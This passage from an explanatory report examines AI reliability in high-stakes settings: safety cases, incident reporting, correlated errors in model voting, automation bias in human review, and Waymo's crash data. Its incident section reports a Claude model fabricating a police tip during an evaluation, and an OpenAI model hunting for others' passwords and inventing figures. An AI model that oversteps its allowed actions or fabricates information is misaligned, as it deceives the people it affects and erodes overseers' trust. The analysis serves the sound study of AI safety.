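These safety cases deal mainly with models that escape controls, act against instructions or help someone do serious harm. They could support part of a hospital's argument, such as the claim that the model is unlikely to tamper with other systems. They can't replace evidence about drug orders, because OpenAI doesn't know which patients the hospital treats or how well its pharmacists check those orders.

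### Releasing in stages and watching the results

Even a good safety case rests on tests, which may differ from real use, so the hospital would start with a few wards. Suppose it has experts review all of the first 10,000 drafts. If the model performs as expected, with one harmful draft in 1,000, they will find about 10. The hospital could decide in advance to stop if they find 18 or more. This rule would stop a model that performs as expected about 1.4% of the time, and a model with twice that rate of harmful drafts about 70% of the time.

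The hospital should count harmful drafts before the checks catch them. If it counted only harmful orders that reached patients, it would expect 0.01 of them in the first 10,000. Even if the system were ten times as dangerous as planned, it would most likely still see none.

It also has to monitor the checks by continuing to plant errors and recording how many get through. UL 4600 similarly has developers of driverless cars choose measurements that would show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. EASA suggests asking how a developer will detect changes in the data, declining performance and misuse after a system enters service.

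### Reporting incidents

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a form for witnesses, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site gave no description.

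Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A list of prohibited actions protects only against hazards somebody thought of. A test that let the model submit forms only on an approved list of sites would have prevented the false tip even if nobody had considered police websites.

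The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this and several other incidents on 9 October, and says they had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

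The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened only those nine days.

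OpenAI set itself such deadlines in September 2026 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It will disclose straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, can take longer. The six incidents it disclosed at the same time dated back as far as October 2025. In one, a model could not find the company earnings figures it needed, so it searched public code for other people's passwords to online services and then made up the figures.

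An OpenAI research lead told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. California does require large developers to report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the EU AI Act will generally give providers of high-risk systems the same time to report a serious incident. But these laws focus on severe harm or loss of control, so a false tip that ended up in a spam folder would probably not have to be reported. American aircraft operators, by contrast, must notify accident investigators immediately after an accident and after certain serious incidents, including some in which nobody was hurt.

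Harmless incidents are worth reporting because they are more common than disasters and may have the same causes. If a pharmacist at one hospital catches a tenfold overdose in a model's draft, other hospitals that use the model need to know, because it may make the same mistake there.

### Reassessing after a change

When a system changes, engineers have to work out which parts of the safety case still hold. Suppose the invented hospital adopts a new model that makes half as many harmful errors, or one per 2,000 drafts. The list of hazards and the tolerable rate stay the same. But if the new model's errors are more plausible, the checks may miss three in 1,000 of them instead of one. The rate of harmful orders is then

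$$\frac{1}{2{,}000}\times\frac{3}{1{,}000}=\frac{1.5}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

which is 50% above the limit, even though the new model is twice as good. The hospital would find this out only by testing the checks again on the new model's own errors. A manufacturer's change control plan could miss the problem too, unless it required tests of the pharmacists and the model together.

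## Can voting, backup systems and human review make up for an unreliable model?

A backup helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the model it protects. Language models often give the same wrong answers, and human reviewers tend to accept a model's mistakes, so backup models and human review both catch fewer errors than multiplying the separate failure rates would suggest. Even so, a model using voting has completed more than a million steps without an error, though the task suited voting unusually well.

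### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three models answer every question, the majority answer wins, and each model is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3\times0.05^2\times0.95+0.05^3\approx0.007,$$

or 0.7%. Now suppose that a fifth of each model's errors come from one shared cause, such as a mistake in a textbook that all three developers used for training. That cause makes all three models wrong on 1% of questions, and the majority is wrong about 1.5% of the time, twice as often as before.

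| Models voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, a fifth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.0% |

With shared errors, going from three voters to nine barely lowers the error rate, and no number of voters brings it below 1%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves a general version of this for repeated answers from one model. As the number of answers grows, the vote's error rate falls only to the share of cases on which the model is more likely to be wrong than right.

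A best-of-three vote would raise the accuracy of the random worker from the first section from 90% to 97%, but the patterned worker would stay at 90%.

### Programs that failed together

Long before language models, engineers proposed dealing with unreliable software by having separately written versions of a program vote. That method relies on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. Individually, six programs never failed, and 23 were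 right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone.

Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says some of them misdescribed it. The programmers were students, most with only a few months of work experience, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional teams. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers should use the method with care and allow for shared errors when they calculate its reliability.

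A second program can also be useful without a vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways used a similar arrangement in which a mismatch turned the signals red. This works where the system has a safe state to fall back on, but it can't detect a mistake that both programs make.

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 12 models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages. A vote among five versions raised the share of fully correct programs from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. The proportion fell below 30% when one model wrote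 all the versions. Changing the programming language or the prompt helped much less than changing the model.

### How often language models share errors

Two models that are both wrong may still give different answers, which would at least alert someone to a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they give the same wrong answer instead. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are easier to mistake for the right one. But a majority vote still fails when most of the models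 choose the same wrong option, whatever the reason.

More capable models seem to share more of their mistakes. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}.$$

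Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, it is $0.8^2+0.2^2/3$, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.42. The full version of $\kappa$ also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Those models are old, but the First Exam found that current models also tend to fail on the same prompts.

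Similarity between models also distorts grading. When Qwen2.5-72B graded other models' answers without an answer key, it marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version scored with a key, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

What matters for safety is how often a model and its checker are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this as

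$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. If one model errs 10% of the time and the other 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases when $\rho$ is zero. At 0.25, the average correlation they found between open models' written verdicts on false claims, the figure is 2.1%. It can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model.

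In one set of tests, using a checker from a different company helped only slightly, and less than using an accurate one. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose slightly.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some of the errors that two models share without using an answer key. For example, they ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It missed the rest because at least one model was consistently wrong, and the test can't distinguish consistent wrong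 answers from correct ones.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2,$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Many of these items are ambiguous, though, and an "error" here means disagreeing with most of 100 human annotators. That standard favours people, so Kohli's estimate that panels of ten people are worth four to six votes probably flatters them.

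Choosing among models' answers cannot help when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). Correlations between pairs of models predicted about half that many shared failures, though some of the 17 could be mistakes in the answer key. Voting can also miss a right answer that some of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

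However, there is some evidence that choosing diverse models helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels chosen for their diversity with other panels of similar ability. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine. Most of the gains were small, around one question in 100. The largest drop in wrong answers, 4.3 per 100, came on the hardest benchmark, where the diverse panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. In a high-stakes role, fewer wrong answers could be worth having more questions left unanswered.

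For a hospital, a conventional program may be a better backup than another language model. One that rejects any dose above a fixed limit, for example, doesn't take the patient's diagnosis into account, but the prompts that cause a language model to make mistakes shouldn't affect it. Both can still fail together if they read the patient's weight from the same wrong record.

### One model in thousands of jobs

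Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different system, and each system has a 1% chance of misreading a new drug's label. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals will misread it, and their doctors can notice the error by checking with other hospitals. If all 1,000 use the same model, there is a 99% chance that none of them misreads the label and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is ten failures either way, but the shared model's worst case is 100 times that. Checking with another hospital would then give false reassurance, because it would have made the same mistake. Once somebody finds the mistake, though, one correction can fix it everywhere.

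Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If each firm ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere ($0.75^{20}$). If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, about 20% still got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. In a fuller simulation, where each firm hired one person, applicants who found work did better when all firms used one model, because the top-ranked applicants had more offers to choose from. But if the shared model wrongly rejects an applicant, every firm rejects them.

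### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models of 2025 began to fail at around six or seven disks when they tried to write out the whole solution in one go.

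The researchers split the task so that each call to the model, the small and cheap GPT-4.1-mini, made a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. For each move they sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If the model picks the right move with probability $p$ and always makes the same mistake otherwise, an answer that must lead by $k$ votes is right with probability

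$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and no voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero. Requiring a two-vote lead before accepting a move cuts the error rate per move to about one in a million, which gives a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake. A three-vote lead cuts it to one in a billion and gives a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical for long tasks.

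The formula assumes that every move is equally hard, but a few were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been right only 40% of the time on even one move, the vote would probably have chosen the wrong answer and ruined the run. The researchers reduced this risk by discarding any answer that was very long or badly formatted instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and discarding suspect answers made it less common for the first two votes on a move to both be wrong.

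Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The researchers supplied a strategy known to work, so the model only had to carry it out. A few numbers describe everything relevant about the current position, so no step depends on a long history. Each step has one right answer under that strategy, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could also measure the error rate beforehand. They could replace a discarded answer for the price of another call.

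Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, and that they tested whether models could carry out a plan, not devise one. Some high-stakes work includes similar tasks, such as copying prescriptions into a new record system. Diagnosing a patient is much harder to split into steps, because nobody can list the steps in advance and two good doctors may word the same conclusion differently.

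### When a person checks the model

Many plans for using AI in high-stakes roles have a person approve what the model produces. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operator has to watch a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly. When it does fail, the operator has to take over at the hardest moment, with skills that have faded from lack of practice.

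Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can make someone follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right on 20% of images and the most experienced on 46%.

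Two trials from 2025 planted errors in language models' output. Biro and colleagues gave 20 American primary care doctors 18 drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. Thirteen to 15 of the doctors missed each error, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. In Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Doctors who received wrong suggestions in three of the six cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received only correct ones. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone. Both trials were small simulations, and doctors with real patients might take more care or have less time.

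Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors as models make fewer of them. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If pharmacists reviewing a model's drug orders behave similarly, a model that makes 90% fewer errors will reduce the errors that reach patients by less than 90%, and a hospital that tests its pharmacists with many planted errors will overestimate the share they catch on an ordinary day.

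### A second checker in numbers

THERP, the method for predicting human error described in an earlier section, starts with $N$, the chance that a checker working independently would miss an error. Its formulas, given in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, raise that chance according to how much the checker depends on the first person's work. The table applies them to a pharmacist with an $N$ of 1% who reviews drafts from the previous section's hospital, where one draft in 1,000 is harmful.

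| Dependence | Chance of missing the error | If $N$ is 1% | Harmful orders that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Low | $(1+19N)/20$ | 6% | 1 in 17,000 |
| Moderate | $(1+6N)/7$ | 15% | 1 in 6,600 |
| High | $(1+N)/2$ | 50.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The hospital's safety target allowed its checks to miss only one harmful draft in 1,000. Under low dependence, even a checker who would never err alone misses one in 20, so no amount of skill or training would meet the target. The formulas' constants come from expert judgment about people who work together in power plants, not from measurements of people reviewing AI. But the doctors in Biro and colleagues' trial missed about two thirds of the planted errors, which is worse than the rate in the "high" row.

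### Do people and models make different mistakes?

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that a mediocre model can still make people safer. Radpour is responding to a benchmark of laboratory hazards whose creators judged models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of the hazards. Radpour calculates that if a researcher misses 20% of hazards and a model misses 40%, only 8% ($0.2\times0.4$) get past both. If a tired researcher misses half, adding a model that misses 30% would cut the share missed to 15%. A model doesn't get tired or grow careless about familiar dangers, so its errors should differ from a person's.

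The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.25, the formula from Gorbett and colleagues raises the first figure from 8% to 13%. If the model misses everything the researcher misses, the figure stays at the researcher's own 20% and the model adds nothing.

People and models seem to find different things hard when they work separately, as the First Exam suggested. Kelly and colleagues found that at least one model made a mistake at least once on 60 of the 86 final seed questions that all four human raters solved. A person who answered the same questions independently could have caught many of the models' mistakes.

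But a reviewer who sees the model's answer first is not working independently. Suppose the researcher relaxes because the model is also looking for hazards, and now misses half of the hazards the model misses, instead of a fifth. Together they then miss $0.4\times0.5$, or 20%, the same share the researcher missed alone. If the researcher missed more than half, the laboratory would be safer without the model. Radpour recognises that uncritical deference is the most dangerous case, but the projected gains don't account for it.

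Frequent false alarms weaken human review, because people soon learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. If one experiment in 100 has a serious hazard, and a model flags 70% of the hazardous experiments but also 10% of the safe ones, about 93% of its warnings will be false.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Radpour cites in support, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was the stronger partner and worsen them when the AI was. This supports Radpour's proposal to use a weak model as an extra check, but it counts against relying on people to catch the rare errors of a model that outperforms them.

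The order in which a reviewer works might matter more than the model's accuracy. A pharmacist who works out the dose before seeing the model's draft stays partly independent of it, but this saves much less time than starting from the draft. A hospital could reserve this kind of review for its most dangerous drugs.

### Referring doubtful cases

If a model could refer the cases it is unsure of to human reviewers, they could concentrate on the cases that need them. Whether this works depends on discrimination, described in an earlier section, which measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases and refers the 20% it is least confident about. If its confidence scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, the results are as follows:

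| Discrimination | Share of errors referred | Error rate on the cases it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 20% | 5.0% |
| 54% | 24% | 4.8% |
| 65% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 82% | 64% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.07% |

To keep errors below one in 1,000 on the cases it handles alone, the model would need discrimination of nearly 99%. The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker scored 54%. Gorbett and colleagues did better on a related problem, with a detector that uses models' internal activity to find false claims that two models have both accepted. It scored 82% on the kinds of question it was trained on, but only 64% to 66% on new kinds. A hospital would therefore have to test any such detector on its own cases, and retest it when those cases change.

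Disagreement between models may also signal an error. On Kohli's panel, the judges were right 90.9% of the time when unanimous and 63.1% when they weren't. Sending every disputed item to people would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but people would have had to review 68% of the items, and one in 11 of the others would still have been wrong. The million-step system could discard answers on weak suspicion because it needed only another cheap call to the model to replace them, whereas a hospital would need a doctor's time.

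Referral also leaves the hardest cases to people, who make mistakes on them too. If the model's discrimination were 99% and doctors erred on 5% of the cases referred to them, the overall error rate would be about 1.1%, and the doctors would make nearly all of the errors.

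## How have AI systems compared with people in driving and medicine?

On city streets, Waymo's driverless taxis are in about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. No medical AI has a comparable record. Language models have matched many doctors on written cases, and one helped clinicians in Kenya make fewer mistakes. But studies that looked for dangerous advice from language models have found it, though many of the models they tested are now old.

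### Waymo's record on city streets

Driving offers the fullest comparison because police and regulators already count crashes and miles. Most self-driving software isn't a language model, so the results are more useful for learning how to compare machines with people than for judging how reliable a chatbot is.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, had logged 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash counts alongside the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Both counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

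| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Follow-on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
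| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All injury crashes, including other types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Intersections account for almost half of the total reduction in crashes. Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because even a carefully driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Nine head-on crashes set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, but these numbers are too small to show whether the rate fell.

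Three crashes killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the expected 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study mostly by Waymo employees, covered 56.7 million miles. Its estimate for serious crashes was much less certain, an 85% reduction with a plausible range from 39% to 99%. The study also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, and none of the 11 crash types it examined was significantly more common for Waymo.

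### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo has to report nearly every crash, but human drivers don't. The US government estimates that 32% of injury crashes and at least 60% of crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore mainly compares crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, and raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the unreported 32%.

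The benchmark starts with police reports and traffic counts from the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways, which Waymo's published comparison also excludes, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. In simplified form, the human rate is

$$r=\frac{1}{1-0.32}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{c_i}{m_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven in area $i$, $c_i$ is the number of human-driven vehicles in police-reported injury crashes there, and $m_i$ is the number of miles people drive there. The formula counts vehicles instead of crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two of the vehicles whose miles are in the benchmark. Counting it once would make people look almost twice as safe.

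The human benchmark depends heavily on how crash rates are weighted by location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving in the centre and the rest in the suburbs, their average is three, but the fair benchmark for Waymo would be five if it did three quarters of its driving in the centre.

The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction, the benchmark would be 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that reporting varies by place, so a national estimate of unreported crashes may not suit its cities. It also can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

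Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, but this seems to explain little of the reduction. In a study covering 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for those built between 2018 and 2021.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, used a different method to study crashes that driverless-car companies had reported to the government from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, and the others included many very minor knocks.

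Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost identical to Waymo's own figure. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

The two analyses differ more on San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues' figures imply 76%, and only 35% for reportable crashes of all kinds. The main reason is probably the human benchmark. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of that gap. Most of the rest probably arises because Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets where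 it drives, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs. Their benchmark therefore understates how often people crash on the streets where Waymo drives, so 35% is likely an underestimate.

Some of the independent results are too uncertain to be useful. Waymo's reportable crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only two such crashes there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, and the true figure could be anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's later data, with far more miles, suggest a large reduction.

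About half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt, which makes the injury rates look somewhat better. But Waymo says that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction.

The independent check still depended on Waymo's mileage data, which the government doesn't require the company to release. Other companies release little or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry has no common standard for evaluating safety claims.

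### What the data show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. IIHS's data give a rough idea of how close it is. Between 2021 and 2024, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, again excluding freeways. At that rate, they would have been involved in

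$$271.3\text{ million}\times\frac{4{,}895}{222\text{ billion}}\approx 6$$

fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

News organisations have reported at least two fatal crashes involving Waymos in that period. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another driver. Average human drivers would have had two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that Waymos are involved in fewer deaths. The human rate also isn't weighted to the streets Waymo uses.

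In both crashes, other people's driving appears to have been the main cause. It also appears to have been the main cause of a fatal crash in Dallas in August 2026, outside the five areas in Waymo's data. A car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Counting every fatal crash regardless of fault treats Waymo and human drivers equally, but there are so few deaths that one reckless driver can change the result.

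Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer, objected when Waymo began to say it was saving lives. He calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that at its pace then of about 50,000 paid rides a week, the company might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. Waymo has since grown well beyond that pace, so the estimate is out of date, but the company concedes his main point in its own statement about significance.

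Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations test whether the software can avoid mistakes that people make, but they can't reveal deaths that only the software would cause.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that had stopped this way. By late November, the school district in Austin had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars there. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused.

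Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles and that violations continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the regulator happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in an online registry of AI incidents. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

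Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. An association of state school-transport directors estimated from a survey of bus drivers that American motorists did so about 45 million times in the 2023–24 school year. Without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encounter, we can't tell whether they pass them at a higher rate than people do.

More unusually, the fault persisted after a correction. An Austin school police official said that 98% of drivers who get one ticket for passing a bus don't get another. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because its fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. But a ticketed driver usually understands the rule from then on, on any street and in any light, whereas a software update may fix only the situations its engineers reproduced. Every car also gets the same update, so thousands of vehicles share any remaining weakness.

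### Stalled in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and at intersections, blocking traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but they sent so many requests at once that replies were slow, and the cars waited.

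This was a common-cause failure, because the power cut left many cars needing help at the same time and overloaded the people who provide it. Asking for help is a sensible safeguard when only one car needs it. Human drivers also slow down at intersections where the signals are out, but they don't all depend on the same small team to tell them to continue.

Waymo suspended its service that evening and later said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless passenger services, looked into the incident.

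A stalled car that delays an ambulance doesn't add to the crash rate unless something hits it. Hawkins, a transport journalist, reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that its figures include every crash in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. Including those crashes accounts for collision risk, but doesn't measure how a delay affects a patient waiting for the ambulance.

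### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June 2026 after some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame after the recall, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic.

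Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the state to resume service. It also stopped freeway rides everywhere else. The California halt was its second there in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Two more recalls followed later in November, one because vehicles entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet. Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

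Neither Waymo's published comparison nor IIHS's study covers freeways, so the company's low crash rates are not evidence of its safety there. When Waymo expanded to freeways, it went beyond the operating conditions its record supports. A person with 20 years of safe city driving could probably be trusted on a freeway, but that inference relies on how human skills carry over to new situations.

### Doctors and language models on written cases

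Medicine is the nearest comparison for language models, but most of the evidence comes from written cases. Takita and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 83 studies published up to June 2024 that tested generative AI on diagnosis. The models were right 52% of the time on average. Non-specialist doctors did about as well as the models (a difference of 0.6 percentage points), while specialists did 15.8 points better.

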